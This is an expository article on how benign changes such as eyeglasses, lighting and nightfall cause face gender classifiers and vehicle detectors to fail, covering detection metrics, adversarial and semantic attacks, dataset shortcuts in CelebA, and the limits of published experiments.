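# How glasses, lighting and darkness cause face and vehicle classifiers to fail

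## What perception systems do, and what counts as a benign change

A perception system is software that turns camera images into labels, such as "woman" for a face or "car" for a shape on the road ahead. Such systems sort photographs, unlock phones and help cars to brake, and many of them score very well on standard tests. They can still fail after an ordinary, plainly visible change that would not alter a person's answer. For example, a gender classifier labels a face correctly, then gets it wrong after somebody adds glasses to the picture. Another classifier recognises a car in a street scene, but calls it a truck or a traffic sign after an edit changes the time of day.

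Both cases come from experiments in which researchers deliberately edited images. We need separate evidence to know whether the same thing happens when a person puts on real glasses or the sun sets over a real road. Distinguishing edited images from these real changes requires some vocabulary.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Developers make one by running it on many images whose labels they already know and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. With each label, the classifier also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. A classifier whose only labels are "car", "truck" and "traffic sign" will assign one of them even to a photograph of a cow.

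A gender classifier chooses between two labels, "male" and "female", and its developers train it on labels that annotators assigned from appearance. An "error" is therefore a disagreement with an annotator's reading of a face, which may not match how the person identifies. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommends that datasets either use self-identified labels or clearly mark the labels as perceived.

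Driving needs more than one label per image, because a street contains many objects and their positions matter. A detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes YOLO, a detector that is old but simple enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose a dashboard camera photographs a road with one car on it.

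1. The software resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and treats it as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of the car is responsible for finding it.
2. A neural network processes the whole image once. For each cell it outputs two boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence value, plus one set of probabilities over the 20 kinds of object on its list. That makes 98 boxes, most of them around nothing.
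3. The software multiplies each box's confidence value by the probability of each kind of object. The result is the confidence score for "there is a car in this box".
4. It discards every box whose score falls below the detection threshold, a cut-off that the user sets.
5. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same car, it keeps the one with the highest score and removes the others.

Training pushes the confidence value in the second step towards zero if a cell contains no object, and towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true box if it does. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

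An example with invented numbers shows how darkness can remove a car from the output. By day, the box around the car has a confidence value of 0.8 and the probability of "car" is 0.9, so the score is 0.72. At dusk, these values fall to 0.5 and 0.7, and the score is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the car appears in the output by day but not at dusk. The network still responded to the car at dusk, but too weakly to pass the threshold in the fourth step. A lower threshold would keep the car in the output, but probably also some boxes around shadows and reflections.

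Developers try to prepare their systems for varying light. During training, Redmon and colleagues randomly altered the exposure and colour saturation of their images by a factor of up to 1.5. This range is modest, and more than brightness changes at night. Headlamps dazzle the camera, and a car may be visible only as a pair of red lights.

Some newer detectors skip the fifth step. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a version of the same family that outputs one box per object directly, which saves time. An earlier paper on that version, *YOLO26* (2025), calls it the first YOLO release to work this way, though the 2026 paper lists YOLOv10, from 2024, as already doing so. Skipping the step removes the setting for spotting duplicates, but each box still has a score, and somebody has to decide which scores are too low to act on.

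### How mean average precision scores a detector

A classifier's score is the share of images it labels correctly. A detector can miss objects or report objects that are not there. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are right. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, so one pair of precision and recall values describes a detector at only one threshold.

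Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard attempt to summarise the whole range. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the version for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled images. The evaluator ranks all detections of one kind of object by confidence score and works down the list. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real object by at least a chosen IoU and no earlier detection was matched to that object. The evaluator recalculates precision and recall after each detection, and these values form a curve. Averaging the precision along the curve gives the average precision (AP) for that kind of object. Averaging AP over all kinds of object, and over several IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, gives mAP.

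This is a reasonable way to rank detectors against each other, but it is a poor guide to what a detector will do on a given road. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) constructs three hypothetical detectors with an identical AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects and makes no false detections, another finds every object but draws a near-duplicate box beside each, and the third falls in between. The difference between missing half the cars and counting every car twice matters greatly for a braking system.

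AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Oksuz and colleagues point out that setting the scores to 0.01 would leave AP unchanged, so long as their order stayed the same. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) makes the same point with illustrated examples. If nightfall cut every score by a third without changing the order, AP would be the same at night as by day. But a system with a threshold of 0.8, a value that Oksuz and colleagues cite from a published video detector, would discard every box, because even a perfect score of 1 would drop to 0.67. Real darkness is unlikely to affect scores so uniformly, but a good night-time mAP still does not guarantee that a detector with a fixed threshold will report the cars in front of it.

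### Three kinds of change

Researchers have made image classifiers fail with very different sorts of change, and the word "adversarial" often covers more than one of them.

**Imperceptible perturbations.** Here somebody alters the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, and chooses the alteration so that the classifier errs. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, survey the methods. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, fits on a line:

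ρ = ε · sign(∇J(θ, I, ℓ))

The loss J measures how wrong the classifier is about image I, whose correct label is ℓ, and θ stands for the classifier's internal numbers. The gradient ∇J gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would increase the loss. The method moves each pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction, and ρ is the resulting pattern of changes. Akhtar and Mian report that this method produces error rates of roughly 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ε as small as 2. They also note that the fooled classifiers often attach high confidence to the wrong label, so the confidence score can't be relied on to reveal the error.

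Such a result shows that the classifier's rule differs from the one people use, since its label can depend on patterns that people do not notice. It does not give an error rate for ordinary use, where nobody alters the pixels to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also criticises it as a model of attack, arguing that the rules of this research do not capture real security concerns.

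Research on adversarial examples may still be relevant to everyday failures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that classifiers' errors on adversarial examples and on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. If that is right, a classifier that is easy to attack is probably also fragile under random noise. Glasses change an image differently from random noise, so extending the finding to them would require separate evidence.

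**Benign changes that occur by themselves.** A benign change is a visible, ordinary change, such as a person putting on glasses or night falling, that leaves the right answer the same for a human observer. Nobody is trying to make the classifier fail. To study these changes, researchers collect photographs taken under each condition and count the errors. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the most useful for safety because it measures how often the classifier errs in the dark, provided that the photographs resemble the dark roads where the classifier will be used.

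An error rate alone cannot identify the cause of the errors. Night photographs differ from day photographs in more than light. They may show different streets and traffic, and have more motion blur. Comparing photographs of the same person with and without glasses, or of the same parked car at noon and at midnight, isolates the cause better, but these photographs are harder to collect.

**Benign changes found by an optimiser.** A semantic adversarial example is an image edited in a meaningful, visible way, where the edit was found by searching for one that makes a classifier err. The glasses added to fool the gender classifier are an example. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) examines what an adversary could do by altering only specific attributes of an image. Its method uses a generative model, a network that produces images, with adjustable settings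 for those attributes. An optimiser adjusts the settings and checks the classifier's response until the label changes. The search is much like the one for imperceptible perturbations, but it adjusts a few meaningful settings instead of thousands of pixels.

A successful search shows that the edit can produce at least one natural-looking picture on which the classifier fails, but not how common such pictures are. An optimiser may try many settings and keep the only one that works, and that setting may not match any glasses sold. The generative model may also change the skin or the background while it adds the frames, in which case the glasses are not the whole cause. A failure when glasses are added to a picture therefore does not show that the classifier generally fails on people who wear glasses.

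### Distribution shift

The usual explanation for failures under ordinary changes is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat any collection of images as a mixture of domains, such as day and night, and define shift as a difference in the domains' proportions between training and use.

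If the training images include no night scenes, the model has to generalise to a domain it wasn't trained on. If night scenes are present but rare, the model has trained on some, but training may have favoured the more common scenes. In that case, the model may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

A change in lighting does not always make a classifier less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on about 65,000 driving images to predict whether each of nine categories, such as cars and pedestrians, appeared anywhere in the picture. It was slightly more accurate on a test set with no daytime images (89.7%) than on one that mixed daytime images with images from other times of day (87.1%).

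This result is less surprising because roughly half of the training images were not daytime images, so the classifier had many examples to learn from, and because the task was easy. A pair of tail lights is enough to establish that a car is present, while drawing an accurate box around that car is harder. Koh and colleagues also attribute the result to the ease of the task, and they contrast it with earlier studies in which detection did get worse outside daytime. The result may also be confounded, because if pedestrians and bicycles are rarer at night, answering "no" is right more often and accuracy rises without any better recognition. The result is good evidence that darkness does not make every vision task fail, but weak evidence about detectors, which are what a car needs.

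### Average, per-condition and worst-case accuracy

How bad a failure looks depends heavily on which accuracy somebody reports. Take an invented classifier and an invented test set of 10,000 images. Of these, 95% show daytime scenes, on which the classifier is right 99% of the time. The other 5% show night scenes, on which it is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55%.

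That excellent figure almost completely hides the classifier's accuracy at night. The classifier makes 95 mistakes by day and 150 by night, so the night images, a twentieth of the total, account for about 61% of the errors. The average also depends on the mix of day and night images. For a driver who does half their driving after dark, the same classifier is right 84.5% of the time, and during a night drive it is right 70% of the time.

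The average also gives a team that wants a better overall figure little reason to improve accuracy at night. Raising daytime accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds as much to that figure as raising night accuracy from 70% to 79.5%.

The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each condition, for example 99% by day and 70% by night. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for American defence evaluators, recommend test sets that vary in conditions such as time of day and weather. They add that evaluators can measure performance on subsets even when unsure how common each condition will be. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers publish such breakdowns with every model they release, covering both groups of people and environmental conditions.

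Breaking results down by condition requires enough images of each condition. If the invented test set had 1,000 images instead of 10,000, only 50 would show night scenes, and the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

"Worst-case accuracy" has two meanings. Koh and colleagues use it to mean the lowest accuracy among a set of named conditions. One of their examples is a classifier of land use in satellite images that reaches 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which is its worst-case accuracy. The meaning in research on adversarial examples is much stricter, because an image counts as a success only if the classifier is right under every change that the rules allow.

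A second invented example shows how far average and worst-case accuracy can differ. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 faces, each with 50 pairs of glasses, and errs on two of the 50 pairs for every face. Its average accuracy with glasses is 96%, but its strict worst-case accuracy is zero, because every face has some pair that causes an error. Using an optimiser to search for glasses that cause errors gives a result close to the worst case, while testing people in their own glasses gives one close to the average.

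*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a middle course, requiring a model to be right under most changes rather than all of them. If the model had to be right for only nine in ten pairs of glasses, all 100 faces would pass. The paper's experiments use small benchmark images, such as handwritten digits, which are very different from roads at night. For safety, it also matters which changes the model gets wrong. Two bad pairs of glasses in 50 may be tolerable if they are scattered at random among wearers, but much less so if they are the two most popular frames on the market.

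## Face classifiers from controlled portraits to web photographs, 1990s to 2018

Long before deep networks, researchers knew that one ordinary change could ruin a face system's results, and they first measured the effect of changing the direction of the light. They studied face recognition, in which software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Researchers paid more attention to gender classifiers and glasses later, once they had large collections of labelled web photographs.

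### Moving the lamp

In *Face Recognition*, Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) examined whether a photograph changes more when the light moves or when a different person sits in front of the camera. They had reported a first version at a conference, also as *Face Recognition* (Moses, Adini and Ullman, 1994). The photographs showed 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches. A robot held the camera, and one thing changed at a time: the lamp's side, the viewpoint or the man's expression.

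For the lighting test, the comparison worked as follows.

1. The software measures the distance between two photographs of the same man, one lit from the left and one from the right. In the simplest version, this is the average difference in brightness between pixels in the same position.
2. It measures the distance between that man and each of the other 24, with both faces lit from the same side.
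3. If any of the other men comes out closer, the software has missed the face.

With unprocessed photographs, the software recognized none of the 25 men. It also confused each man with every one of the others, so a few similar faces can't explain the result. Moving the lamp from one side to the other changed the image more than replacing one man with another did.

Engineers already had remedies for changing light, most of which converted the photograph into something that light should affect less. Suppose a lamp simply becomes brighter. Every pixel value I then changes to roughly aI + b, with the same a and b across the whole image. Software can cancel this by searching for the a and b that bring one photograph closest to the other, and measuring only the difference that remains:

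d(I₁, I₂) = min over a, b of ‖a·I₁ + b − I₂‖

A local version of this method fits separate values of a and b to each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Other remedies replaced the brightness values with their logarithms, differences between neighbouring pixels, or an edge map. Some systems used Gabor-like filters, which respond to stripes of a chosen width and direction.

Face classifiers have more trouble when a lamp moves sideways than when it gets brighter. One cheek darkens while the other brightens, and the nose's shadow moves to the other side of the face. The shadow also creates an edge in the image where the skin has none.

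Adini and colleagues tried 107 of these representations, and most missed more than half the men. The best, a filter that responded to horizontal features such as eyebrows and the mouth, still missed five of the 25 and confused each of those five with about 40% of the other faces. Horizontal features like these stand out by their colour rather than by shadow, so their edges remain visible when the light changes. The lamp also moved horizontally, which disturbs horizontal features least, so the test may have been easier for this filter than one with a lamp moving up and down.

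Correcting for light made smiling faces harder to recognise. Software recognised all 25 men when they smiled if it compared unprocessed photographs, but missed about a third of them after the same kind of horizontal filter was applied.

People did far better, correctly identifying more than 97% of new photographs of the same faces in a related experiment. When the researchers turned the faces upside down, accuracy under new lighting fell to 89%. An edge map works equally well either way up, so this drop suggests that people cope with changes in lighting partly through what they know about faces. Adini and colleagues concluded that software would need such knowledge too. Storing every combination of conditions instead would require 60 photographs of each person for just four lighting set-ups, five viewpoints and three expressions.

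### Indoor and outdoor photographs in 2002

By 2002, companies were selling face recognition to governments. That summer, the US government tested ten companies' products on photographs the companies had not seen. Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) reported the results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*.

The lighting experiment used verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares a new photograph with the one on file. The verification rate is the share of honest claims that the system accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of impostors that it accepts. A system can always raise its verification rate by accepting more impostors, so the testers compared systems at a false accept rate of 1%.

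The photographs on file showed 787 people under studio lamps. The best system accepted 95% of honest identity claims when the new photograph was taken the same day in the same studio, but only 54% when it was taken the same day outdoors. The executive summary gives the outdoor figure as "only 50%". The outdoor set contained 444 photographs, which gives the 54% a margin of error of about five percentage points, far too small to account for the drop.

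The better systems no longer had much trouble with indoor lighting and performed about equally well under studio lamps and overhead fluorescent light. They still had trouble with sunlight, although the outdoor photographs also had changing backgrounds, so light was not the only difference.

The systems' failures seem to come from outdoor photographs themselves, rather than from having to match them to indoor ones. The full evaluation report by Phillips and colleagues describes a test with outdoor photographs on file instead of indoor ones. The results were about as poor as when systems matched outdoor photographs to indoor ones taken on a different day. This makes sense if the sun lights a face differently from one photograph to the next.

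The same evaluation also included good results that could easily have hidden this failure. On comparable indoor tests, error rates had fallen by about half since 2000. The largest test used 121,589 visa photographs of 37,437 people, and the best systems accepted 90% of genuine identity claims. Consular staff had taken those photographs with standard equipment, usually against a white background, and the applicants faced the camera. Controlling photographs this way, as passport rules also do, is effective where somebody can enforce it, but it does not help with photographs taken in the street or on holiday.

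None of the sets of new photographs in the lighting experiment isolated the effect of glasses or sunglasses, and the men in the earlier experiment by Adini and colleagues wore neither. Both studies measured the effect of light, but neither gives an error rate for eyewear.

### CelebA and networks trained on web photographs

Deep networks offered a way to deal with different lighting without anyone writing formulas for it. In FaceTracer, an earlier system for labelling faces, engineers picked regions such as the cheeks and mouth, and the software combined measurements of colour and brightness from them. A deep network learns from the pixels which patterns to use. If its training photographs show women in sunshine, under a flash and in shade, all with the same label, a pattern that works only under a flash produces errors, and training reduces its influence. The method needs a very large number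 of labelled photographs, which the web could supply.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from online media, became a standard source. It contains 202,599 images, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Male". In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) describe the faces as varying in lighting, in pose from frontal to full profile, and in whether they are partly covered. About 160,000 images are used for training, and the rest for validation and testing.

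Rozsa and colleagues trained a separate 16-layer network for each of the 40 attributes. The networks' average error on the test images was 9.20%, compared with 12.70% for the best earlier deep network and 18.88% for FaceTracer. Many of the attributes are rare, so a rule that ignores the photograph and always gives the more common answer has an average error of 19.96%, slightly worse than FaceTracer.

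The "Male" label is a better test because its two answers are about equally common. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) lists a classifier for CelebA's attributes with 98.68% accuracy on "Male" and 99.52% on "Eyeglasses". Results like these on photographs in all sorts of light made it reasonable to think that the old problem had gone.

But researchers usually test such a network on images from the same collection as its training images, with the same mix of lighting and poses and the same patterns in who wears glasses. High accuracy shows that the network works on this mix, but not how it responds when one factor changes and the rest stay the same, which Adini and colleagues had tested.

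*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) reports that a professional labelling company supplied the labels, and therefore treats "Male" as perceived gender. It also found that annotators had applied some labels inconsistently, or differently to men and women. For example, the men labelled "Young" look much older than the women labelled "Young". A network can score well by reproducing these patterns, because the test labels contain them too.

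### How glasses become a shortcut

In CelebA, the labels "Eyeglasses" and "Male" tend to occur together. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) grouped the attributes by how strongly they occur together and placed "Eyeglasses" in the same group as "Male", "Goatee", "Gray Hair" and "Wearing Necktie". *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on a subset of 30,000 images and found a correlation of 0.26 between the networks' predictions for "Eyeglasses" and "Male", where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

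Suppose, for illustration, that glasses appear on 13% of faces labeled "male" and 2% of those labeled "female" (these are not counts from CelebA). With equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between glasses and the "male" label would be about 0.21, so the rates are at least plausible. *A Replication Study* (2019), which examined the contested claim that software can predict sexual orientation from faces, found a similar gap in dating-profile photographs, with eyewear on 20% of straight men and 4% of straight women.

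With the illustrative rates, glasses are 6.5 times as common on men, and they multiply the odds of "male" by the same factor:

odds with glasses = odds from the rest of the face × (13% / 2%) = odds from the rest of the face × 6.5

If a woman's face, ignoring eyewear, looks 20% likely to be male, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Glasses raise the odds to 1.625, a probability of 1.625 / 2.625, or about 62%, which changes the label from "female" to "male". The absence of glasses is much weaker evidence, because most men in these photographs don't wear them either. It multiplies the odds by 87/98, or about 0.89, which lowers the probability for the same face from 20% to 18%.

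Multiplying the odds that a face is male by 6.5 changes the label only if the classifier was already uncertain. A face that starts below about 13% male stays below 50%, and one that starts at 2% rises to about 12%. A classifier can therefore treat glasses as evidence that a face is male and still label most women with glasses correctly.

The example gives reason for caution about Serianni and colleagues' inference, from the correlation of 0.26, that neither label would influence the other much. A correlation summarises all faces, and more than nine in ten faces in the example have no glasses. The cue hardly matters for those faces, but it can determine the classifier's answer for the few with glasses.

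Training favours the shortcut because it reduces errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faces, each 20% likely to be male on evidence other than glasses, 200 are labelled "male" and 800 "female". At the illustrative rates, 26 of the men and 16 of the women wear glasses. A classifier that ignores glasses labels all 1,000 faces "female" and makes 200 errors. One that uses glasses labels the 42 faces with glasses "male", which corrects 26 errors and adds 16, for a total of 190.

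Now put glasses on all 1,000 faces. Nobody's gender has changed, but the second classifier labels everyone "male" and gets all 800 women wrong.

| Classifier | Errors on the original 1,000 faces | Errors after adding glasses to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores glasses | 200 | 200 |
| Uses glasses | 190 | 800 |

The second classifier gets ten more of the original faces right than the first, but makes 600 more errors on the altered ones. It would still score higher on an ordinary test set, which is drawn from the same collection as the training images.

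The shortcut works on the original photographs because the men in them wore glasses more often than the women. When an experimenter adds glasses to every face, glasses no longer help distinguish men from women, but the classifier still applies the old factor of 6.5. The same failure can occur with unedited photographs, for instance if they come from a place where women wear glasses as often as men.

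The example simplifies by treating glasses as independent of the other evidence, although in CelebA they tend to appear with grey hair and neckties. A classifier that has already used those cues should give glasses less weight. A network also doesn't calculate odds explicitly, though training it to output accurate probabilities pushes it towards similar behaviour.

Glasses may also cause errors by covering part of the face. Serianni and colleagues used attention maps, which show the regions of an image that most affect a network's answer. Their "Male" networks relied heavily on the area around the eyes, but networks trained only on faces with glasses relied on the mouth instead. They concluded that "Eyeglasses" and "Male" depend on different features in the same part of the face, and that this overlap does not come from a bias in the model.

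The experiment is good evidence that glasses hide useful cues, but weaker evidence against the shortcut. If every training face has glasses, a classifier cannot use them to separate men from women. The shortcut can arise only in a collection that mixes faces with and without glasses, such as CelebA as a whole.

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports an experiment that edited glasses into pictures. Almost all the answers that changed went from "female" to "male". A classifier that uses glasses as a shortcut for "male" would produce this pattern. So might one that associates eye make-up with women, if the glasses hide the make-up. Both mechanisms could affect the same answer.

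### Errors that a tiny change corrects

Rozsa and colleagues searched for imperceptible perturbations that would make their networks misclassify correctly classified faces, and also for ones that would correct the networks' existing mistakes.

Each network outputs a number; a value above zero means "yes", and any other value means "no". Like the fast gradient sign method, this method uses a gradient to find the direction in which to change the pixels. It moves the image in that direction, doubling the step until the answer changes, then searches between the last two points for the smallest change that alters the answer. A changed image counted only if a similarity score designed to approximate human perception rated it nearly identical to the original. In one example, a change too faint to see corrected a network that had labelled a man "female".

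The researchers ran this on 1,000 training images and all 40 networks. An imperceptible change could correct nearly 73% of the wrong answers but alter only about 37% of the correct ones, the latter figure being calculated from the paper's counts.

After two passes through the training data, the networks had made 2,918 errors that a tiny change would correct. By the end of training, a tiny change could still flip the classification in 1,639 of these cases, even though the networks had trained on the same images with the right labels.

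Many errors on ordinary photographs, then, lie very close to the boundary between the two answers. Glasses wouldn't necessarily push a face across it easily, because the method searched for the most effective direction of change, while the change made by ordinary glasses isn't selected for its effect on a classifier.

### Error rates by group

Error rates also differ between groups of people, which researchers had noticed before deep networks. Phillips and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison of eight gender classification methods, all of which made fewer errors on men than on women. A second study from that year, on photographs from the web, found the same pattern.

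*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined commercial gender classifiers for intersectional differences. These are differences between groups defined by two characteristics together, such as darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

Reporting error rates by gender and by skin tone separately can hide a much higher rate for one combination of the two. Suppose an auditor tests 100 darker-skinned women, 100 darker-skinned men, 100 lighter-skinned women and 100 lighter-skinned men, and the classifier makes 30 errors on the darker-skinned women and two on each of the other groups. The error rate is 30% for darker-skinned women, but only 16% for all women, 16% for all darker-skinned people and 9% overall.

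Park and He report that outside audits, and the revisions companies then made to their systems, reduced error rates for darker-skinned women. Those revisions may have done little to reduce errors caused by glasses. To find out, an auditor would have to divide each group again into faces with and without glasses. At the illustrative rate of 2%, a group of 100 women would include only two who wear glasses.

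## Experiments that edited glasses into faces and night into streets, 2018 to 2020

If a gender classifier uses glasses as evidence for "male", adding glasses to women's faces should change some of its answers. By 2018, generative models could produce convincing faces and add glasses to photographs, so researchers could test this without asking anyone to pose. Because they usually let an optimiser choose the edit, most of their results concern the most damaging image it could find.

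### Faces drawn from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new pictures instead of editing photographs. They trained a generative model to draw each picture from a label, such as "female", and a list of random numbers. An optimiser then adjusted the numbers to make the classifier under attack give the wrong label, keep a second classifier's label correct, and keep the numbers close to a random starting point so that the search would not produce the same face every time.

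Nobody had ever labelled Song and colleagues' pictures, so the researchers showed each one to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and took the majority's answer. Researchers who change pixels very slightly do not need this step, because they can assume that the right answer stays the same. Workers could choose "N/A" if a picture did not look genuine or fitted none of the labels. Song and colleagues counted a picture as a success only if it fooled the classifier and the workers gave it the intended label. Success rates were above 84% on two collections of digits and on gender classification with CelebA.

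The human check made a large difference. Against one classifier of handwritten digits, the success rate was 88.8% overall but only 57.3% for pictures meant to show a "1". The classifier didn't label any of those pictures a "1", but for the other 42.7%, most workers didn't see a "1" either, so the classifier had not clearly made a mistake.

This success rate covers only pictures that an optimiser had already selected because they fooled the classifier, and the errors may be easy to correct. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training, which means training a classifier on images that fool it, quickly defends against the method. The generative model stays fixed during the search, so the classifier can learn to correctly label the pictures that model can generate.

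Drawing a face with glasses from scratch also leaves no original without them for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the glasses caused the error.

### How an optimiser adds glasses to a photograph

Joshi and colleagues started from photographs instead, and compared the classifier's answers before and after an edit. They describe the editing software as a function G(x, a), where x is the photograph and a is the attribute vector, a list with one number for each attribute the software can change. If the software can change only glasses, a is a single number, positive for glasses and zero or negative for no glasses.

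Most of the experiments used an editor called a Fader Network. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture, using a separate number, *a*, that indicates whether the person wears glasses. During training, another network is trained to detect the glasses from the code, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Once the code no longer reveals the glasses, the decoder has to rely on *a* to determine whether to draw them. The user can then change *a* gradually to edit the glasses in the picture.

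The optimiser moves the slider for each photograph as follows.

1. The editor produces an edited face, G(x, a), from the photograph and the current value of a.
2. The classifier gives the edited face a score for each label.
3. The optimiser calculates a loss from these scores: L = max(0, score for the original label − score for the other label). The loss is positive while the classifier keeps its original answer, and falls to zero once the other label catches up.
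4. It traces the loss back through the classifier and the editor to find which way to move a, and moves it a little.
5. It repeats these steps until the classifier's answer changes or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a woman's face a score of 0.9 for "female" and 0.1 for "male", so the loss is 0.8. Moving the slider to 1 adds glasses and changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the loss to 0.2. At 1.4 the scores are 0.48 and 0.52, the label becomes "male", and the search ends.

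The fourth step requires access to the classifier's internal numbers, which an outsider would not normally have.

The formula in the paper has the two scores the other way round. As printed, it would give zero loss for every face that the classifier gets right, so the optimiser would have nothing to reduce. This is probably a misprint, since the searches did find errors.

### Accuracy on 500 edited faces

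Joshi and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CelebA and ran the search on 500 randomly chosen test photographs. For comparison, they tried ten random settings of the attributes on each face and kept the setting on which the classifier did worst.

| Attributes that the editor could change | Accuracy after the search | Accuracy on the worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
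| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Eyeglasses, age, nose shape (three editors in a row) | 18% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape, eye shape (three editors in a row) | 20% | 93% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five plus eyebrows (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

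The glasses edit lowered the classifier's accuracy the least of the three single edits, but still brought it close to random guessing. When an editor could change age, chubbiness and pale skin together, the classifier got only 1% of the faces right.

The search did not always find the worst edit. With five attributes and AttGAN, another type of editor, ten random settings reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the search reduced it only to 70.4%. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than the search found, including for glasses.

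Some of these edits may also change the correct label. If software draws a moustache on a woman's face, a human annotator might well label the picture "male" too. Changing the shape of the nose could have a similar but weaker effect. Workers like those in Song and colleagues' experiment could have identified such pictures, but Joshi and colleagues report no check with human viewers. Glasses are a better test in this respect because they do not normally change how people label a face.

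### Glasses found by search and glasses met by chance

The 52% is the classifier's accuracy after a search, not its accuracy on people who wear glasses. Of the 500 faces, the classifier got 240 wrong after the search and 55 wrong with the ten random settings. So for at least 185 faces, some setting of the glasses slider caused an error, but none of the ten random ones did.

A rough calculation shows how rare the fooling settings must be. Suppose that the random settings were spread evenly along the slider, and that the same fraction w of the slider fools the classifier for each of the 240 faces. The chance that ten random settings all miss this part is

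(1 − w)¹⁰.

If the classifier failed on the same fraction w of the slider for every face, w would have to be about 2.6% for 185 of the 240 faces to show no failures. The fraction will vary from face to face, but for most of them the classifier seems to fail only on a small part of the slider.

Even the 89% accuracy is a pessimistic estimate for randomly chosen glasses, because it counts a face as an error if any one of ten settings fools the classifier. A person wearing a pair of glasses has only one setting. The 55 faces counted as errors each failed on between one and ten settings, so the average accuracy on a single random setting was between 89% and 98.9%.

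That range isn't an error rate for real eyewear either. If the random settings covered the whole slider, about half were negative and produced no glasses, so accuracy on the pictures with glasses could be lower. The comparison still shows that the fall to 52% depended heavily on the search.

### Limits of the face experiment

The slider ran from −3 to 3. CelebA's labels are "yes" or "no", which the editor represents as 1 and 0, so a value of 3 is far outside its training data. At that setting, the editor may draw glasses heavier or darker than any real pair. The small part of the slider that fools the classifier could lie at this extreme, but the paper does not report the settings at which the searches stopped.

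Joshi and colleagues print several edited faces that have severe visual artefacts but that the classifier still labelled correctly. They conclude that neural networks tolerate large changes to meaningful attributes better than changes to pixels. They also found that requiring a natural edit made the adversary's task harder, and that classifiers still labelled a significant subset of the edited faces correctly, including just over half of those edited with glasses.

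Poor picture quality probably does not explain the errors when a single editor redrew the face. The editor redraws the entire face and loses some detail at random settings too, yet the classifier got most of those pictures right. Picture quality is a more plausible explanation where three editors redrew the face one after another. Accuracy was then only 55.6% even at random settings of glasses, age and nose shape, and Joshi and colleagues note that the repeated redrawing made these pictures less sharp.

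The classifier was small, with three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, and two fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into an answer. Three years earlier, Rozsa and colleagues had trained 16-layer networks on the same photographs. We can't tell from this experiment whether a larger network would resist these edits better or worse.

The paper also gives two figures for this classifier's accuracy on unedited photographs, 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. On 500 faces, the higher figure means one or two errors and the lower means 22. This discrepancy matters little for the 240 errors after the search, but 22 would be two-fifths of the 55 errors at random settings, leaving many fewer that could be attributed to glasses. The results for age suggest that the higher figure is correct. The classifier got 96% of the faces right at all ten random age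 settings, which would be surprising if it got only 95.6% right without any edit. With 500 faces, though, the difference between 96% and 95.6% could be chance.

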